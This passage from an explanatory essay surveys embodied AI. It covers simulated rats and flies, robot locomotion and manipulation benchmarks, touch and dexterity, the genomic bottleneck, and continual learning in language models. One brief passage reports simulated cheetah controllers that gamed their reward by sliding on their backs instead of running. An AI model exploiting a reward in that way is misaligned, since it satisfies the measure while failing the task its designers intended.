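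The results support the claim about testing AI, but they give much less support to the claim about building it. Claude Fable 5 led most reasoning and programming rankings when it solved 3 of the 85 ActiveVision items, so those rankings had not shown how poorly it examined images. However, models are improving at maps and unfamiliar mazes with more training and better tools, without first being given the abilities of a chick.

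A robot has to get its information through cameras. It has no text map of the kitchen to work from, and it can't spend fifteen minutes working out whether it can pass between two chairs. Unlike a model given a single photograph, it can move its camera and look again, but only if it detects that the first view was not enough.

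## Motor control in animals, simulated bodies and robots

A robot that has found a gap between two chairs still has to get its body through. People do this without thinking, so they rarely notice how difficult it is.

Bodies are hard to control partly because they have many joints. The simulated rat in *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 38 motors. Even if each motor could only push, pull or relax, there would be more than a million trillion combinations at every instant, while a chess player usually has about 35 legal moves. Many combinations also produce the same movement, so a film of a rat doesn't show which muscles moved it.

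Delays make control harder. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and someone walking at normal speed covers 28 centimetres in that time. Their brain therefore has to predict where the foot will be when the command arrives. Contact makes these predictions less reliable, because a foot in the air meets almost no resistance, but a moment later the ground pushes back with the weight of the whole body. Walkers also can't undo a mistake, such as slipping on an icy step.

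### Reflexes, rhythms and habits

Animals cope with delays partly by controlling their bodies at several levels. The spinal cord produces the fastest responses, without waiting for signals from the brain. When a sudden load stretches an arm muscle, nerve cells in the spinal cord make the muscle contract within about 0.03 seconds.

The spinal cord can also produce longer patterns. In 1911 the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown showed that a cat's spinal cord can generate the alternating rhythm of walking without signals from the brain or the legs. In later experiments, cats with severed spinal cords stepped with their hind legs on a treadmill and adapted to its speed. Because the lower levels work partly on their own, the brain can start or speed up walking without directing each muscle.

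With practice, a slow, planned movement can become a fast habit, as when a driver learns to change gear while holding a conversation. In 2015 Risa Kawai and colleagues at Bence Ölveczky's Harvard laboratory trained rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart, then removed their motor cortex, a region on the brain's surface that helps to control movement. The rats still performed the sequence, but rats that had lost their motor cortex before training could not learn it. The laboratory later found that the learned movements depend on the striatum, a deeper region.

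The experiment shows that the part of the brain an animal needs to learn a movement may differ from the part it needs to repeat it. It doesn't show that every practised skill can do without the motor cortex, since a stroke there can leave a person's hand almost useless.

### How a simulated rat learns to move

A simulated animal trained only with rewards for completing a task may move unlike any real animal. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) introduced the first virtual rat, which solved several tasks after this kind of training but often moved unnaturally. Most later work starts by training the simulated animal to copy a real animal's movements.

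Zhang, Yang and colleagues record a moving rat with cameras. A program works out the rat's joint angles from the recording and fits them to a skeleton in a physics simulator. A neural network receives signals about the simulated body, along with the poses the real rat took over the next few moments. It sends commands to the body's motors, the simulator calculates how the body moves, and the network is rewarded for staying close to the recording. Reinforcement learning changes the network to increase its total reward over time.

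The exact formula varies between laboratories, but a typical reward at one moment is

r = w₁e^(−k₁P²) + w₂e^(−k₂D²) + w₃e^(−k₃J²) + w₄e^(−k₄F²) − cE

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The reward at that moment |
| P | Distance between the simulated body and the recorded one |
| D | Difference between the directions the two bodies face |
| J | Difference between their joint angles |
| F | Distance between the positions of their paws and heads |
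| E | Energy the motors use |
| w₁ to w₄ | How much each kind of match counts |
| k₁ to k₄ | How quickly the reward shrinks as the mismatch grows |
| c | How much the energy use counts against the total |

If P is in centimetres and k₁ is 1, the first term gives the full reward when the two bodies are in the same place, 37 percent of it when they are 1 centimetre apart and 2 percent when they are 2 centimetres apart. The energy term discourages wasteful movements, such as tensing opposing muscles for no reason.

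The full training set had 842 five-second clips, about 70 minutes of walking, rearing and grooming, but Zhang and colleagues got most of the benefit from about four minutes of it. The simulated rat first learned to match position and direction, and only later the limbs. On new recordings, its body parts were typically about 7 millimetres from their targets, less than 5 percent of a rat's length. In long recordings, 83 percent of attempts were still on track after two minutes.

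### Comparing the network with a rat's brain

In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google DeepMind used a simulated rat of this kind to study the brain. They recorded neurons in the motor cortex and striatum of real rats while filming their movements, then had the simulated rat copy those movements. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from features of the real movement, such as joint angles and speeds, and separately from activity inside the artificial network.

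The network's activity was the better predictor in both brain regions. That fits the idea that both regions help to work out which commands will produce a desired movement, since the network had to solve the same problem. The researchers had originally left out many neurons because of a programming error. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) fixed the error in a correction to *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*. The corrected comparison covered 1,788 neurons in the striatum and 1,095 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions did not change.

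The network predicts neural activity better than joint angles do, but this comparison doesn't show that it works just like a brain. Under Feather and colleagues' stricter standard, the model should differ from a rat's brain no more than one rat's brain differs from another's. The lever experiment is another reason for caution, because neurons in the motor cortex may be active during a movement that the rat could make without them. A match there therefore doesn't prove that the network has reproduced whatever controls the movement.

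The virtual rat of 2024 could also only imitate, so it had no way of deciding where to go without a recording to follow. Researchers have since reused the part of the network that turns intended movements into motor commands, and trained a second network to choose those movements. This resembles the layered motor control of animals, because a new task no longer requires learning to walk again. With this arrangement, Zhang and colleagues' rat learned to climb out of a bowl-shaped landscape, while a network trained from scratch failed.

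The network that moved more naturally was slower. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the reused network for running at a chosen speed, it reached only about 0.6 metres a second, near the top of the range in the recordings it was trained on. A network without that training did better at the task, reaching 2 metres a second, but its jittery gait, which no rat uses, would make it much easier to tell from a real rat.

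*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes SCAMPER, a virtual rat that can explore. Earlier controllers could generate random movements, but usually stayed in whatever behaviour they started with, so a walking rat kept walking. SCAMPER has an additional network that learned how real rats switch between behaviours. A policy chooses from moment to moment whether to explore this way or pursue a goal. Exploration matters in foraging tasks where rewards are rare, because a rat that doesn't explore may not find any.

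### From imitating flies to running their wiring

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, used microscope images to build an even more detailed simulated body for the fruit fly, with 67 parts and sticky feet that grip slopes. They trained one network on about an hour of walking and another on 43 seconds of flight. For flight, they supplied a basic wing beat, and the network learned small adjustments to it.

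The simulated fly was typically within 0.25 millimetres of the real one, about a twelfth of its own length, on flight paths it had not trained on. When walking, it kept about as many feet on the ground as real flies do at each speed. With simple eyes and another network to steer it, the simulated fly could also follow a winding trench without touching the sides.

A careful observer could still tell the simulated fly from a real one. Real flies changed their wing-beat rate by up to 40 beats a second in sharp manoeuvres, while the simulated fly changed it by 10 at most. The simulated fly also adjusted its front legs more when turning left than when turning right, which real flies don't do. Vaxenburg and colleagues did not compare their networks with recordings from a fly's brain, and they did not intend the networks as exact models of its nervous system.

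A fly's actual wiring can also drive a simulated body. Biologists have mapped the neurons and connections of one female and one male fly. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, turned each map into a network of about 160,000 simple simulated neurons and connected it to a simulated body without training the network.

The fly showed several reflexes, such as extending its proboscis when sugar touched its mouthparts and resisting when a leg joint was pushed. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 trials with different artificial muscles and motors, so it depended mainly on the wiring. Leg circuits also produced rhythms when Muñoz Arias used a smoother model of their neurons. But the fly could not hold itself up, coordinate its six legs or keep its balance in the air. It needed conventional controllers for walking and stable flight, although signals from the wiring could steer those controllers.

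This would be expected if the lower levels of control are partly independent, but the failure to walk doesn't show that the fly's wiring is insufficient. A wiring map shows which neurons connect and how often, but not how strong each connection is or which chemicals are present. Training may make up for some of this missing information. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used a fly's wiring as the structure of a trained controller, which could move a simulated fly.

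The additional controllers can also make wiring look more capable than it is. Muñoz Arias rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which navigated by smell, and found that the navigation came from a hand-written rule that took only a single number from the simulated nervous system.

### How close the simulated animals are to passing

None of these animals would pass the embodied Turing test for a whole species, although short clips of the rat or fly might fool a non-expert.

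| Simulated animal | What it can do | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | Walk, rear, explore and forage with natural movements | No nesting or social life; simplified senses and touch |
| Fruit fly | Walk and fly along chosen paths | No complete day of feeding, courtship and escape |
| Mouse | Reach with a forelimb driven by nine simulated muscles | In this model, the rest of the body |
| Zebrafish | Swim in response to what it sees, in simplified water | Much of its behaviour outside swimming |

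The simulated rat is probably the closest, because it can move naturally and pursue goals. But in Zhang and colleagues' simulator, paws produce contact forces only against the ground, so a grooming rat makes the right movements without its paws exerting any force on its face. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) lists similar simplifications across species. Most models have rigid bodies and crude senses, and water and air are hard to simulate accurately.

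More movement data won't fill all the gaps. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-authored, proposes training simulated animals on brain recordings as well as behaviour. This could help a simulated animal respond as the real one would in situations that no camera has recorded, but nobody has yet shown this for a whole rat or fly.

### How walking carries over from simulation to robots

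Robots have no recordings of how their bodies should walk, but they can practise in simulation. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a walking policy on thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and it then worked on the real robot.

A control policy trained in simulation can easily fail on a real robot, because real motors respond late and real floors are slippery. The usual remedy is to vary the simulation during training. One simulated robot is heavier, another has weak motors, a third walks on ice, and all of them receive random pushes. A policy that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with the real robot, because the real robot is effectively another variation.

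In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy that was given the exact shape and friction of the simulated ground. They then trained a "student" policy to choose the same actions using only the robot's recent joint movements, which a real robot can measure. If a foot sinks further than expected, for example, the student can respond to soft ground without visual input. The real robot walked through mud and snow, which the simulator had not included.

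The success of legged robots suggests that some animal abilities are easier to engineer than others. Simulators model stiff legs on firm ground well enough to give robots almost unlimited practice. They are much worse at modelling wet cloth, soft fruit and fingers that bend around an object, so a robot that runs faster than Usain Bolt may still be unable to unpack the shopping.

### Robots that learned from human text

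To build robots that handle objects, developers increasingly start with a vision-language model, which has learned from text and images that people made, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The model takes the robot's camera image and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and outputs arm movements, often through a smaller network that specialises in action.

In 2023, Google DeepMind showed the value of training a robot model on text and images from the web. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, its RT-2 model succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had learned mostly from robot recordings. RT-2 was also much larger, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the web material made the difference, but a version trained without that material did very badly. RT-2 could also pick up a toy dinosaur when asked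 for an extinct animal, although it had not learned what "extinct" means from robot recordings.

This is evidence against the building claim that animal abilities provide the foundation for language and reasoning. Here, engineers worked in the opposite order, starting with knowledge that people had put into words and pictures and using it to improve a machine's ability to act.

General knowledge learned from text is of limited help with motor control, because text describes what a mug is for in far more detail than how hard to grip it. *CAPEX* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The model moved an object from the counter to a cabinet in 2 of 20 attempts, and in 12 of 20 once it could learn from earlier attempts. When moving an object from a drawer to the counter, it went from 0 successes to 13. General knowledge was evidently not enough for these tasks,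 but a modest amount of experience made a large difference.

### How often robots succeed

Demonstration videos are poor evidence of what robots can do. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a room that someone has arranged to avoid the robot's weaknesses. Careful measurements in real homes that are new to the robot are rare, so the best available evidence comes from simulated homes and from real robots in more controlled settings.

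Two systems scored very differently on tasks from the same simulated kitchen set. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a model that trained on a large amount of video and averaged 78.1 percent on simple tasks, such as closing a fridge. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) describes another model, run by the test's maintainers, that completed 23.6 percent of 1,500 attempts across 50 simple and multi-step tasks.

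| Task | *ZimaBlue* | *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* |
|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge | 96% | 53% |
| Turn on the electric kettle | 90% | 23% |
| Close the blender lid | 42% | 13% |
| Deliver a straw | 32% | 3% |
| Get toasted bread | 28% | 0% |

The better model still packed identical lunches successfully only 6 percent of the time. Its scores come from its own developers, and others can't always reproduce such scores. *RoboSeed* (2026) re-ran several published models. One had an official score of 95 out of 100 for passing a block between two arms but scored 5 in the re-run. Another went from 96 to 98 on the same task. Different software or settings could explain the first model's drop, so it doesn't prove that the published score was dishonest, but a buyer could have the same problem.

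Changing the home causes failures too. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Google's Gemma model as the controller of a household robot in simulated homes. Gemma passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed 9 of them in at least one of ten other homes. In seven of the eight homes where researchers ran the cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it. A conventional program completed all the tasks in this comparison, so they were still possible in those homes.

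General AI models do poorly on a broader range of robot tasks. In *RobotWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 16 of 84 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13. Each model had one attempt per task, so the difference is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better.

Specialised models do better with real robots on limited sets of tasks. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 64 of 100 tabletop trials, which included putting a marker in a mug and stacking bowls. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) reports 66.7 percent on six real-world tasks for a system from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, but only 16 percent on a separate set of tasks called RoboDojo. These figures don't measure how often either robot would succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the drop between test sets suggests that two in three would be optimistic.

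Even much higher scores might be too low for a home. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 percent of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. They quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who now expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years. Three years earlier, Tan would have said "Probably not in my lifetime". Such a large change shows how uncertain these expectations are.

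These results partly support Zador and colleagues' view that perception and movement make up most of the work in building general AI. Much of that work remains, years after language models learned to write and reason. However, the order in which engineers have done the work does not fit this view.

### Brooks on touch, and the reply

Brooks, who built insect-like robots in the 1980s, doubts that the current approach will give robots skilful hands. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that developers are collecting the wrong data. The companies Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots largely on videos of people using their hands, but a video doesn't record what the hands feel.

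A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman. They detect when a glass begins to slip, often before anyone could see it move. When the neuroscientist Roland Johansson numbed a volunteer's fingertips, the volunteer could still see and move normally but took several times as long to pick up a match and light it.

Brooks accepts that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he thinks this worked because engineers already knew how to capture the relevant signals. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. There is no comparable tradition for touch. Brooks also points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that text and video training data were already online, while companies must pay people to demonstrate manual work.

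Some touch data exists, but it is scarce and crude compared with what a hand senses. Brooks mentions gloves that sometimes record forces, and a few systems let people feel a little of what a remote-controlled robot touches. Durability is also a problem. Newman notes that companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but that none of these survive heavy use.

Those who expect more data and larger models to be enough can point out that people already do many jobs by controlling a robot using only its cameras. If a remote operator can fold a shirt without feeling it, touch can't be essential for folding shirts. A model might learn to infer forces from what it sees, such as a sponge changing shape. Robots can also learn to use their hands through practice, without human touch data. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube without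 touch sensors, though it completed the hardest scrambles only about 20 percent of the time.

These replies work best for tasks that need little touch. The French machine that folded towels for 18 hours could rely on wide pinches and camera images. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, estimates that current demonstrations are accurate to 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for a towel but far too imprecise for a shirt button. OpenAI's robot hand learned to handle one object through practice instead of human demonstrations, but this does not show that the skill carries over to other objects.

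The evidence so far supports Brooks on fine handling, but not his conclusion that human-like dexterity is decades away. If touch data are the main obstacle, better sensors and paid demonstrations could remove it faster than he expects. Both sides have a financial interest in the question. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, while Figure and Tesla need investors to believe that human-like dexterity is close. A fair test would use tasks that people can do blindfolded but not with numb fingers, such as finding a key in a full pocket. If a robot trained only on video could do them, Brooks would be wrong that robots need touch data to learn fine handling.

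### How much came from neuroscience

Neuroscience has influenced these robots less than one might expect from Zador and colleagues' programme. Its older contributions to reinforcement learning and image recognition still matter, but the leading robot models are built on transformers, which draw little on neuroscience. The robot models' recent gains came mainly from web data, robot recordings and computing power.

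Much of the influence has gone from engineering to neuroscience. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a simulated body for copying recorded movements, an idea they took from computer animation and robotics, and SCAMPER extends a method for animating humans. Neuroscientists then used these tools to study rats.

Layered control is more plausibly an idea that robotics took from animals. In 2025 the company Figure described a humanoid whose vision-language model updates 7 to 9 times a second, while a smaller network sends commands to the joints 200 times a second. This resembles slow planning above fast reflexes, but engineers would probably have divided the work this way without the example of animals, because a large model is too slow to keep a robot balanced. Brooks's robots are a clearer case, since he took insects as a model when few other roboticists did.

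Some researchers are still trying to use the brain more directly. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) applies ideas from the fly to a walking humanoid, and *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) organises a robot's possible actions according to patterns in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. To show that neuroscience made the difference, researchers would need such a robot to learn faster or fail less often than an ordinary one with the same data and computing power.

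## Inherited wiring and learning from little experience

A foal walks within hours of birth, whereas robots that walk well have usually been trained in thousands of simulated bodies at once. Zador and colleagues also say that animals can generalise from a few observations. This could be because animals have a better way of learning than machines, or because they have less left to learn.

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argued that most animal behaviour is innate, meaning that it comes from wiring that develops without learning. One AI system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to hear that many answers, and nobody labels most of what a child sees.

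The clearest evidence for inherited behavior comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions that newly hatched turtles head for the sea. Newborn chicks expect hidden objects to persist even when everything they have seen suggests otherwise.

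Zador also explains why evolution would favour such behaviour. Suppose one species is born with 98 percent of its adult skill, and a rival is born with 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally good, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is useful when the environment varies too much for instinct. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

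Most abilities combine inherited wiring and learning. Place cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside its nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the rat learns the contents of each map. Even an innate ability needs suitable conditions to develop, which is why *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* calls genetic "encoding" a metaphor.

### Why genes can't contain a wiring list

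DNA has four letters, so each position holds two bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. To record where one synapse leads, a list has to pick out one neuron from 86 billion, which takes

log₂(86,000,000,000) ≈ 36 bits

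The whole list would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, over half a million times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". The roundworm *C. elegans* doesn't have this bottleneck, and its neurons connect in largely the same way in every individual of an inbred strain.

| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 7,000 | 100 trillion |
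| Bits to name one target | 8.2 | 36 |
| Bits for the whole list | 58,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits in the genome | 200 million | 6.2 billion |

The worm's genome could hold more than 3,000 copies of its wiring list. The human genome's shortfall is even larger than the table suggests, because genes also have to build the rest of the body and the list leaves out the strength of each connection.

Human genes must therefore carry rules for growing the wiring. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is a short rule that could wire a grid of any size. Zador suggests that the genome's limited space is an advantage, because it favours general rules that work for many tasks. He points to the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size, as a sign that the human genome could have been larger. But a human genome that large would still hold less than a hundredth of one percent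 of the list, so the bottleneck was unavoidable.

The arithmetic also doesn't show how much of human behaviour is innate. A few pages of rules could specify a brain full of instincts, or one that starts almost blank and learns very well, so the evidence for instinct has to come from examples like the deer mice and the foals.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of rules can carry a useful ability. Zador was one of the researchers. They used two neural networks, a large one that does a task and a much smaller one that serves as its genome:

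1. Give every neuron in the large network a label made of ones and zeros.
2. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
3. Train the small network to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joins.
4. Rebuild the large network from these predictions, and go back to step 2.

They repeated this 500 times for recognising handwritten digits. They then rebuilt the large network once more and tested it without further training, much as a biologist might test a newborn animal. Guessing would score 10 percent on both tasks in the table.

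| Task | Size of the large network | How many times smaller the genome was | Score before learning | Score of a normally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 values | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 values | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million values | 92 | 76% | 89% |

On the video game *BeamRider*, the rebuilt network played almost as well as a trained one even when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network. Compression improved how a simulated cheetah ran. Networks without a genome often learned to slide on the cheetah's back or chin, which earned as much reward as running. Those rebuilt from a genome about a fifth of their size ran normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these networks also adapted much faster, apparently because they didn't have to unlearn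 a strange gait.

These results show that a compact genome can carry a skill, but they are weaker evidence that it helps an animal learn new ones. On the photographs, the rebuilt networks started at a higher level but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level, which surprised Shuvaev and colleagues. A network whose genome came from training on digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a blank one. Moving from photographs to house numbers went better when the researchers passed on only the first layer, which detects simple features. The network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 rounds of training when that layer was passed on through the genome, compared with 4.8 when it was copied directly.

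The method also has an advantage over evolution because what the large network learns feeds back into its genome. Animals don't pass on what they learn this way, although natural selection can slowly turn a useful learned habit into an instinct. Fitting the human brain's wiring into the genome would also require compression by a factor of more than half a million, far more than in the experiment.

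The missing speed-up is the most important result for the building claim. Zador and colleagues' proposal depends on learning new things quickly, which is a different ability from being born able to do something. Inherited wiring may well provide both in animals, but this experiment produced mainly inborn ability.

### The squirrel and the zebra

In 2025 two well-known AI researchers disagreed about what engineers should learn from animals. One of them, Sutton, told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. A squirrel senses, acts and learns from the results throughout its life. Sutton wants AI to learn the same way, without a separate training phase. He argues that the world is too large for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn on the job what their particular clients like.

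Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't start from scratch, because evolution has already done most of the training. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it had to begin with random twitches, as a reinforcement-learning program does, it "wouldn't get very far at all". Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to predict enormous amounts of text and then let it learn by trial and error. Karpathy calls the first stage, known as pretraining, "our crappy evolution". He calls the resulting models "ghosts" because they are imperfect copies of people, assembled from documents that people left behind.

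The zebra is good evidence against learning everything from scratch, but the evidence from human infants is less clear. Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning is maturation, the brain developing on schedule. A 1940 study by Wayne and Marsena Dennis supports this. It found that Hopi babies in Arizona who had spent much of their first months strapped to a cradleboard began walking at about the same age as other babies. But Karen Adolph and colleagues reported in 2012 that toddlers took an average of 2,368 steps and fell 17 times in an hour of free play, and that much practice probably has some effect.

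Some of this learning can't come from instruction either. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton's business partner Khurram Javed points out that nobody can tell you which muscle movements will make your mouth say "Paris", because the movements that work for someone else's mouth would produce a different sound in yours.

By then Sutton's position was also closer to Karpathy's than it seems from the argument over squirrels. He said on the podcast that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that future robots should start as copies of ones that have already learned. He still objects to language models because they learn by imitating people and stop learning once deployed.

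### How good a substitute pretraining is

Patel objected in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that evolution passes on a way of acquiring knowledge but little knowledge itself, while pretraining fills a network with facts. The table supports this objection by comparing the amounts stored in the human genome and in a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the numbers that set the strength of a network's connections.

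| | Evolution | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Lives and deaths of quadrillions of animals | 15 trillion tokens of text |
| What it stores | Less than 1 gigabyte of DNA | About 140 gigabytes of weights |
| What a new individual receives | Instructions for growing a brain | A finished copy of the network |

The model's weights take up about 180 times as much space as the genome. Zador noted a similar difference in 2019. When engineers adapt an old network to a new task, they usually reuse most of its connections, whereas a parent passes on only what fits in the genome.

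Karpathy accepted part of the objection. He said that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general methods for solving problems. The facts may be a hindrance, because models rely on them too much when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep a "cognitive core" of methods. If that works, the result would be closer to what evolution passes on.

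The analogy also changes what it means to learn from little data. By the age of 13 a child has typically heard fewer than 100 million words, while Llama 3 trained on more than 100,000 times as many. This gap overstates the child's efficiency because it leaves out everything the child sees and touches, as well as the generations of animals whose survival shaped the child's brain. It is fairer to compare the child with a model that has finished pretraining. Such a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which researchers call in-context learning. Much of the animal's apparent advantage then disappears for tasks in words, but it remains for running across rough ground, because pretraining on text is a poor substitute for the wiring a zebra inherits.

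The learning that evolution provides is also better at some things than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that later felt sick learned to avoid the flavour, but not the light and noise. Rats that received electric shocks did the reverse. This makes sense for an animal that can be poisoned by food and hurt by things it sees or hears. But it makes fast learning on a task that suits a species poor evidence of general intelligence, which is a problem for the testing claim.

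In *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that animals are under more pressure to be general than language models are, because an animal faces many different tasks and can die from failing at any of them, while a model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" stays in use. Zador concludes more narrowly that natural selection restricts learning to what an animal needs. Both views are plausible, since animals need a wide range of skills to survive, but rats never needed to connect a flash of light with an upset stomach.

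### Why networks forget

A language model can learn from what it reads during a conversation, but its weights normally stay the same. Patel estimates that Llama 3 has only about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each pretraining token. During a conversation, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than understanding, but they fit Karpathy's comparison of the weights to a vague memory of a book read a year ago and the conversation to open pages. When the conversation ends, the model loses what it learned there unless software saves notes.

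Continual learning means continuing to acquire skills and knowledge without losing earlier ones. All mammals can do it. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but Javed describes some who learned to again over two or three years by watching their feet.

Networks find this difficult because different skills share the same weights. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, and two weights, a and b:

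output = a × x + b × y

The network's first skill is to output 10 when both inputs are 1, which it does with a and b both at 5. Its second skill is to output 9 when x is 1 and y is 0. Since b is multiplied by zero here, training changes only a, from 5 to 9. The network has now learned the second skill but outputs 14 on the first. It could have performed both with a at 9 and b at 1. It forgot the first skill because the new training included no examples of the old task.

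Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Brains may do something similar, since a rat's place cells replay recent routes while it sleeps. But repeating enough of the old material takes a lot of computation for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and whoever is updating the model may not have that material.

A language model that seems to have forgotten a skill may still have it. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) describes a model that learned groups of skills one after another. Within a few training steps of moving to a new group, its success on an old one could fall to zero. At first, the model could still perform the old skill if the request named it, but with more training, naming the skill stopped helping. Because the skill initially remained, the researchers stored how to find a skill separately from how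 to carry it out.

### The best results of 2026

One of the most promising methods has a model teach itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and a worked example, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's. In its basic form, the method minimises the average of

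log [P(y given x) / P(y given x and c)]

where x is the question, c is the example and y is an answer the student wrote. If the student gives an answer a probability of 40 percent and the teacher gives it 10 percent, the ratio is 4, and training makes that answer less likely. In practice, a version that measures the difference in the opposite direction worked best.

The method causes less forgetting because the teacher is the same model given examples, so the student doesn't have to change much to match it. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model was right 42 percent of the time without examples and 100 percent with them, so the teacher was good from the start. After ordinary training on the examples, the model was almost twice as far from its original behaviour as the teacher was.

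Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, then software tools, then medical questions. It learned all three skills and largely kept the earlier ones, while a model trained the ordinary way lost each skill soon after it began learning the next. They also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training.

| Method | Every detail right | Right on indirect questions |
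|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-teaching | 89% | 98% |
| Looking up the correct article each time | 91% | 100% |

Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, test whether the model can use the facts, not just repeat them. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a broader test that also checks whether a model replaces outdated information and recognises when it lacks information.

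Three skills are far fewer than an animal learns in its lifetime. Self-teaching also took about four times as long as ordinary training, worked badly in a small model and didn't eliminate forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that a model trained on its own answers improved at programming with little loss on other tests. This makes it more likely that the approach works in general, but it doesn't show that a model could keep learning for years.

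Models have also begun to edit themselves. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights analysed its own mistakes in mathematics. It found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the answers it finished from those that ran out of space, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may later regard Fan and colleagues' paper as a major turning point. The edit is impressive, but it fixed a problem with an existing skill, while a squirrel that works out how to get food from a new bird feeder learns a new one.

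Sutton regards forgetting as "totally curable". He and Javed want every weight to have its own learning speed, so that new experience changes a few weights quickly and leaves most almost untouched. They would also keep adding new, randomly connected units, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. Javed doesn't think this method can be added to an existing language model, which would have to be trained with it from the start. They haven't yet shown that it works at the scale of a language model.

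Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The published results don't show such a solution, but the self-teaching method works on ordinary language models, which weakens the idea that only a new, animal-like design could learn continually.

### Comparing energy use

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses

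20 watts × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

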